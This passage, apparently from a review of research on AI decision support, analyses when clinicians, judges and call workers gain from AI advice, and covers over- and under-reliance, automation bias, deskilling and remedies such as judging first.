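Both conditions compare numbers of cases, not rates. In the first invented example, with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.6, the radiologist rightly keeps their own answer 60 times and wrongly keeps it 45 times, so human correction holds. With *b* at 0.4, they rightly keep it 40 times and wrongly keep it 45 times, so human correction fails. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough for the two together to do better than either alone, because it implies algorithmic correction. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough.

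In practice, people sometimes reject an answer on which they and the AI agreed. Campagner and colleagues show that complementarity then requires the right choices in each condition to outnumber the wrong ones by more than the net number of correct decisions lost this way.

They applied these conditions to data from seven studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The percentages below were calculated from the published counts. The last two columns correspond to *a* and *b*.

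| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | AI's right answer adopted | Own right answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
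| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The advice made clinicians more accurate in all seven studies, but only the last three showed complementarity. In those three, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap". They say a strong system can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

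The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their own right answers, so they were hardly deferring to the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Rejecting correct advice in this way is called under-reliance. In the knee study, the radiologists adopted the AI's answer in 46 of 284 such cases. If they had done so in 93, with everything else unchanged, they would have outperformed the AI.

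The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, so its errors may not have resembled those of a real product. Campagner and colleagues present the studies as an illustration of their theory, not as a controlled test.

### Why a better system can make the pairing pointless

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens to the pairing as AI improves. Their starting point is that the effect of advice is the difference between two quantities:

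change in performance = value of the new information in the advice − cost of using the advice imperfectly

Their example of valuable new information involves a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment when neither flag alone would be.

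But suppose both had looked at the same X-ray and noticed the same shadow. The second flag would then add little, and if it only repeated the first, the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who took the two flags as independent would believe it was 83.1%. Treating sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues build this mistake into their model.

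In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. Each source of information has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise source makes smaller errors. Let *k* be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *s* that of the AI system. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected losses are:

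person alone: 1 / (k + h)

AI alone: 1 / (k + s)

person with AI: 1 / T + 2λs / T², where T = k + h + s

The term 1 / T is the loss that the pair would have if their evidence were really separate. The remaining term is the penalty for overlap, which covers both the smaller amount of new information and the double counting. It disappears when λ is zero. With *k* and *h* both equal to 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the formulas give these losses (lower is better):

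| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

With the weak system, the advice makes the person perform slightly worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. The middle row shows complementarity. In the bottom row, the advice still helps the person, which is augmentation, but the AI would do better alone, which they call automation.

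The amount of overlap determines which of these stages occur. If the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak system helps. Above one half, a weak system does harm, and a system must exceed a certain precision to be useful. Above a higher limit (0.75 for the values in the table), complementarity never occurs, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone once the AI becomes more precise than the person.

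In this model, the AI alone eventually does better than a person with AI advice, because the person's own evidence adds less and less as the system gets stronger, while the person keeps double-counting the evidence they share with it. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, since they could ignore their own evidence when it added nothing, so the person falls behind because they misuse the advice. Training people to recognise shared evidence would keep them useful for longer, and so would building systems that concentrate on what people miss.

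Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" as AI improves, but in their own model that depends on how much of the person's evidence the AI can't obtain. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, only some of which the AI can ever obtain. Suppose the person has 100 equally informative cues, and the AI can obtain at most 100, 50 of which the person also has. With *k* and *h* at 1 as before, an AI with all 100 of its cues would have a loss of 0.500, the same as the person, while the person with AI would have a loss of 0.444. The AI could not improve any further, so it would never do better alone than the person does with its advice. A radiologist and a program given the same mammogram may share nearly all their evidence, whereas a doctor who has just examined the patient has evidence that the program lacks, at least until somebody records it.

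The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is and gives its advice full weight, which is open to question. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The clinicians in the knee and endoscopy studies who stuck to their own wrong answers seem to have made the same mistake.

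Correlation neglect and under-weighting can coexist, and the general division into new information and imperfect use applies to both. But the model's exact thresholds hold only for people who show correlation neglect without under-weighting. Nobody has yet shown where a real clinic would fall between those thresholds, and Amin and colleagues list measuring the overlap as future work.

### What 106 experiments found

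*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of this evidence applies directly to decision support.

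The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread, and corrected for small samples. The result is called Hedges' g, and a positive value means that the person with AI did better than the comparison.

| Results included | Compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
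|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Better of person and AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of person and AI | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | Better of person and AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | Better of person and AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

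On average, therefore, AI advice helped people considerably, but the pair still did somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

In a decision task, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether to recall a woman. In a creation task, they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. Their average gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation usually combines work that needs insight with routine work that AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer to the same question.

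Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone made a larger difference. One experiment in the collection kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

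That may be so, but a preference for one's own answer would produce the same pattern. If, in the first thousand cases, the person keeps 80% of their own right answers when the two disagree and adopts only 40% of the AI's, the pair gets 840 right, which is worse than the AI's 850. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the person alone gets 850 right and the AI 800, the same habits yield 860, which beats both. The person is no better at recognising errors, but favouring their own answers does less harm when they are the more accurate of the two. The clinical counts above show this preference in every study except the colorectal one.

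The experiments differed so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular system. Almost all of the variation between the results (97.7%) reflects real differences rather than sampling error, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of it. The participants ranged from doctors to people doing small paid tasks online. There were also signs that journals favour studies in which AI helped people, so the +0.64 may be too high. The −0.23 may be too low, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that inflated score.

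A lower score can be worth accepting if the person prevents rare but very serious errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. In the earlier example where the pair got 845 cases right, the radiologist corrected 40 of the AI's errors and introduced 45 new ones. If the 40 were missed cancers and the 45 were needless recalls, most screening programmes would prefer the pair.

### Language models as advisers

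Those experiments predate the language models behind today's chatbots, which can discuss a case and draft a letter about it, so they provide little evidence about these newer systems. Trials with doctors have since produced mixed results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study of medical summaries, describes two of these trials. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no more accurately than doctors using conventional resources, although the model alone outperformed the doctors. McDuff and colleagues, however, found that a model made doctors more accurate, even compared with doctors who could search for information in the usual ways.

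In the Goh study, doctors could consult a model more accurate than they were, and they gained nothing measurable from it. This is a failure of augmentation, which is more surprising than a failure of complementarity. The McDuff study shows that doctors can benefit from a model, but comparing doctors with and without a model cannot show that the doctors added anything to it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the available trials and studies. In those that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently outperform it. The three studies that measured time together showed no clear saving. Clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer on average with the model (confidence interval from about 4 minutes shorter to 5 minutes longer). Medical documents improved in quality, but factual error rates remained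 at roughly 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Writing tasks look more promising, consistent with the earlier meta-analysis. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit that were written by doctors, written by AI, or drafted by AI and revised by doctors. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the texts' medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of the revised drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6% of the doctors' own texts and 53.3% of the AI's. By these ratings, the combination achieved complementarity. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital and didn't test whether families understood the revised explanations better.

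The pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* used a common design in which clinicians wrote documents such as discharge summaries either by hand or by editing a model's draft. The edited drafts generally scored higher for quality, and the main analyses found no significant difference in writing time. The researchers reasonably left out a group of unedited drafts, because such drafts are hard to use safely in routine care. Without that group, the trial can't show whether, or by how much, the clinicians' editing improved the drafts.

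Newer models will also make complementarity harder to reach, unless people change how they use them. Suppose the AI in the thousand cases improves from 850 right answers to 950, while the person stays at 800. Even if the person is right on 30 of the AI's 50 remaining errors, only the AI is right in 180 cases. The condition becomes b > 6 × (1 − a), so even a person who catches all 30 errors must adopt more than 83% of the AI's right answers in those 180 cases for the pair to do better than the AI alone. The clinicians in the seven studies adopted between 16% and 81%.

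### A randomised trial in a courthouse

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a known right answer. In a criminal court, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

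The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool that scores three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses nine factors about criminal history together with age, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with some local information to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. The trial randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a first analysis. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, presents a method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone.

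The method treats a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then offends, or demands cash bail from someone who would not have offended. Researchers can count errors of the first kind but not of the second. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would not offend if released. If the judge releases ten fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have demanded unnecessary bail from about ten more. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

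In an invented example, each group has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge releases 700, of whom 150 offend and 550 do not. With it, the judge releases 680, of whom 140 offend and 540 do not. The PSA prevents ten wrong releases and causes ten unnecessary demands for bail. If the two errors count equally, accuracy has not changed.

The actual trial found much the same. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in somewhat more than 30% of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. But the share of wrong decisions did not fall, so the additional agreement seems to have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

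The PSA alone was less accurate than the judge, mainly because following it would have meant bail for more people who would not have offended. No group in the trial received decisions from the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. A language model in place of the judge also did worse. In the meta-analysis, pairs tended to gain if the person was stronger alone. This trial is an exception, because the judge was stronger alone but the advice didn't help.

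The evidence is limited to interim data from one county, and finding no significant improvement doesn't rule out a small one. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay it and go home. And whether someone offends is only one of the things a judge may properly consider.

### How rarely studies measure what happens to patients

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025, about 86% of which reported positive findings. This figure is not directly comparable with the less encouraging result of the meta-analysis, because a study could count as positive if staff liked the software or worked faster, and 54 of the studies did not directly compare people with and without AI. Strong and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and they say their sample probably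 over-represents positive results.

Of the 88 studies about diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of those could have detected complementarity, because the rest did not report how the AI did by itself. The MASAI trial also lacks this comparison, since software alone did not decide the outcome for either group of women. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?*, a separate review of 52 clinical studies, looked for complementarity and found it rare. According to its abstract, junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. This fits the thousand-case arithmetic, because someone who makes more errors has more for the AI to correct. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and describes the results as mixed, often for unclear reasons.

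Most of the research in the Strong review doesn't measure what happens after the decision. Studies of diagnosis usually measured accuracy, sensitivity or time, often with clinicians reading stored cases under controlled conditions. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning judged effectiveness by patient-level clinical outcomes, though these are the studies where one would most expect to find them. A randomised trial in childhood asthma, for example, counted flare-ups, and a study of sepsis alerts included deaths. Strong and colleagues don't give a total for all 140 studies, but say that relatively few connected the human-AI collaboration to outcomes that matter to patients.

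## How people follow, ignore and misjudge AI advice

Many of the clinicians in the previous section gained less from AI advice than they could have because they rejected it when it was right. This mistake is called under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-reliance, is following advice that is wrong. The same person can make both mistakes, so an organisation has to measure them separately.

### Counting switches and refusals

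To measure reliance, researchers record three things in each case: the person's answer before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the final answer. Once they also know the truth, they can sort the disagreement cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes, given here under plainer names:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
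| Wrong | Right | Switches | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Missed correction (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Justified refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Harmful switch (over-reliance) |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns these counts into two rates:

relative AI reliance = helpful switches / (helpful switches + missed corrections)

relative self-reliance = justified refusals / (justified refusals + harmful switches)

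These are the *a* and *b* of the thousand invented cases in the previous section. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases.

The acceptance rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, is much easier to collect, but it doesn't measure quality. Suppose three radiologists each read those thousand cases, of which a radiologist alone gets 800 right and the AI gets 850 right.

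| | Helpful switches (of 150) | Harmful switches (of 100) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 105 | 40 | 89.5% | 865 |
| Radiologist B | 75 | 70 | 89.5% | 805 |
| Radiologist C | 55 | 90 | 89.5% | 765 |

Radiologist A does better than the AI alone, B gains almost nothing from the AI's advice, and C would do better without it. A manager who looked only at how often each radiologist accepted or overrode the advice could not tell them apart.

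Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't solve this either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance or under-reliance directly. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and the two don't always match. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

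Recording a person's first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that people form their own prediction and also consult the AI's. In a busy clinic, a doctor may see the advice first and never form a separate opinion. Most of the experiments in the Raees review used a multi-step procedure. If participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, they did some thinking that a hurried doctor might skip, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in practice.

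### Why people accept wrong advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses an unflagged tumour. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the system flagged her scan.

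Researchers observed physicians following wrong advice long before current AI systems existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammography by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, in which correct advice helped physicians read heart tracings more accurately, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they would have been unaided. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an account of that experiment, reports that the physicians could not effectively filter out the bad advice.

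One cause is that people check less when they have help. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors looked for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked the polyps for them. This makes omission errors more likely, since a doctor who waits for a marker may not look closely at unmarked areas.

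Past success also discourages checking. If a system is right 98% of the time and checking an output takes five minutes, a reviewer will spend over four hours on average for each error they encounter, and may not recognise the error. At that accuracy, skipping a check is nearly always harmless. But a reviewer who has learned to skip checks will probably keep doing so after the system's accuracy falls, when checking would be worth the time.

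De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. A reviewer who has to approve 60 cases an hour has one minute for each on average, even if the official procedure requires a longer review.

Disagreeing with the system can also be risky for the decision-maker. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), asks readers to imagine an expert who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong, and has to defend the decision. Agreeing may seem safer. The doctor in the earlier thyroid example, who had to document and justify any rejection of the software's flag, was in this position.

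De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others. The effect probably depends on what they have to answer for. If an organisation asks for written reasons only when someone overrides the system, agreeing with it takes less effort than overriding it. The organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the advice.

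### Why people reject right advice

People who see a system make a mistake may stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that links this aversion to a lack of control over the system and to not understanding how it works. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes the aversion worse, and letting people adjust the output can reduce it. Some people will knowingly give up accuracy for that control.

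Confidence in one's own judgment has a similar effect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, but accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. *Knowing About Knowing* links under-reliance to an illusion of competence, in which people overestimate how well they do the task themselves.

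False alarms are another cause. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. In the Kelly study of breast screening, only about one flag in seven pointed to a cancer, so a radiologist would learn from experience that flags are usually wrong. But a flag still raised the chance of cancer about eightfold, and a radiologist who stopped looking carefully at flagged areas would lose that information.

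People may be more prone to automation bias in some tasks and to aversion in others. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where people could in principle know the answer, and aversion in forecasts of human behaviour. This isn't a reliable rule. All seven clinical studies in the previous section were about diagnosis, and in five of them clinicians adopted fewer than half of the AI's right answers when their own were wrong.

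### Physicians whose AI stopped working

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers cut the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block of cases, they also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

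According to Neely, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

Neely rightly concludes that the physicians did not reliably override the AI, but they did not follow it blindly either, or they would have scored zero in the last block. If the 81% belongs to the opening block, as the account implies, the physicians did worse there than the AI, which scored 90%, and would have gained by copying it. They seem to have relied on the AI too little while it was good and too much once it was useless. How much the bad advice harmed them depends on how accurate they would have been without any advice.

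It is also less surprising than it looks that so few noticed the change. Suppose, for illustration, that each case has two possible answers, that a physician alone is right 75% of the time, and that the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The physician would then disagree with the AI this often:

| AI's reliability | Expected disagreements in 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 60% | 9 |
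| 50% | 10 |
| 0% | 15 |

A physician could easily miss a rise from six to nine, especially since any disagreement with the AI could be the physician's own mistake. A rise to fifteen should be noticeable, but only to someone who has formed an independent opinion on most of the cases.

This was a laboratory task that tested one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The failure was also much more abrupt than most failures in practice. The abruptness exaggerates the harm, but it should also have made the failure easier to notice, so a slow decline could well go unnoticed for longer.

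### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Feedback about outcomes should help people discover that advice is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

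The classification had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

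| | Patients treated | Judged effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and after 60 outcomes they still believed the labels meant something. When the drug was useless, they also believed it worked.

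The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the 30 others. Physicians would have seen about five more recoveries in the "highly sensitive" group just because they treated more of its patients. To discover that the label was false, they had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups. They also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug.

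That excuse does not apply to the useless drug. The average physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. This was enough to suggest that the drug made little difference, yet physicians rated its effectiveness for this group at 47 on average.

In the experiment with the working drug, the researchers also asked physicians how reliable they thought the AI was. Those who rated it as more reliable were not measurably more influenced by its labels, so asking about trust would not have shown who was at risk of being swayed.

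Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through a survey platform and relied on their own statements that they were doctors. In practice, a doctor would also know the patient's history and could order tests. Nobody told the participants whether the AI had been validated, and they probably assumed that it had, as doctors often do when a hospital introduces a new system. The experiments also don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than other labels. In an earlier study by the same researchers, anonymous internet users made the same mistakes, although the instructions did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based.

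### Call workers who corrected wrong scores

A study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a more encouraging result. Call workers there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse should be investigated. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records, for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

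The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown workers some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers often compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones to investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Later findings supported these choices. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group but only 15% of the rest.

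The workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. When the software marked a case "mandatory" by mistake, they still sent it to investigation 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases marked "mandatory".

The workers did take the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for a "mandatory" marking, the share sent to investigation rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families the county investigated, but not how many.

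The physicians in the Vinas experiments saw only a label, their own decision and an outcome, so they could discover the error only by keeping statistics on 60 patients in their heads. The call workers heard the report and could look up the administrative records, which still held the correct values. If the software had counted no earlier reports about a family, a worker could open the file, find four and correct the score without realising that the software was faulty.

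People need to be able to interpret the evidence well, not just have access to it. The physicians in the heart-sound study could hear the recordings and still made mistakes. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience probably helped them.

That explanation is an inference, because nobody varied what the workers could see. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the tool should have displayed. The study does not establish which children were in danger, and opening a case is a human judgment too. It does show that experts in a real job can resist faulty scores. Researchers could not ethically test this by giving call workers false scores on purpose.

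### Whether people lose skill

People may get out of practice at deciding without the tool, and those hired later may never get that practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss of skill among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

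In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. Afterwards they used it on some days and not on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

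Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. But they could not show that AI caused the fall, because they had no group of centres that continued without AI over the same months. Without such a group, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that a busier schedule could itself reduce detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may just have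 changed their habits.

The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as tiredness or the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations with AI, but this figure does not show whether the doctors had become worse. They may have, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may have been as good as before and the AI added about three percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any real loss was probably in finding less dangerous growths.

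Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. This table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

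Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, though. The less experienced doctors kept gaining practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden any loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. Their adjusted results are also consistent with a modest decline.

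Together, the two studies give some reason to worry about doctors' performance on days without AI, but little evidence of lasting damage. Even a temporary lapse matters if a hospital counts on its doctors to take over when the software fails. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They also point out that giving up part of a task is not always harmful, because doctors may use the time to inspect more of the bowel or assess what they find.

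### Remedies and their results

Many remedies try to make people think harder about the advice, and they often don't work. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures intended to improve how people rely on AI advice had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Nearly all of these studies tested novices, so the results may not apply to specialists. Still, an organisation should not assume that a sensible-sounding measure is harmless.

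A popular proposal is cognitive forcing, which in its simplest form requires people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should stop them from anchoring on the advice. In a 2025 reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that behavioural research suggested cognitive forcing or psychological nudges might help. They cited a 2023 paper by Kunar and Watson, *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*. As its title indicates, that paper is about describing the software as fallible, which is different from making people judge first.

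In the heart-sound experiment, according to Neely, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. The experiment had only 48 physicians, so that difference could partly be chance and doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

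Judging first might not help, because it gives people an answer of their own but does not show them which answer is wrong when theirs differs from the AI's. A physician who is unsure about a heart sound may write down an answer, see that the AI's is different, and switch to it. Recording the first answer is still necessary for counting harmful switches and justified refusals.

Explanations have a mixed record too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped Facebook users understand how the News Feed algorithm worked, but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. Other research found that explanations can mislead people. The Allegheny tool showed only a score, without an explanation or its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have led workers to discover the fault, but might also have persuaded them that they did not need to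 open the original records.

An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something a person can check. "Earlier reports about this family: 0" is easy to compare with the file. A highlighted area on a mammogram is harder to check, because the radiologist still has to judge whether it shows cancer, as they would without the software.

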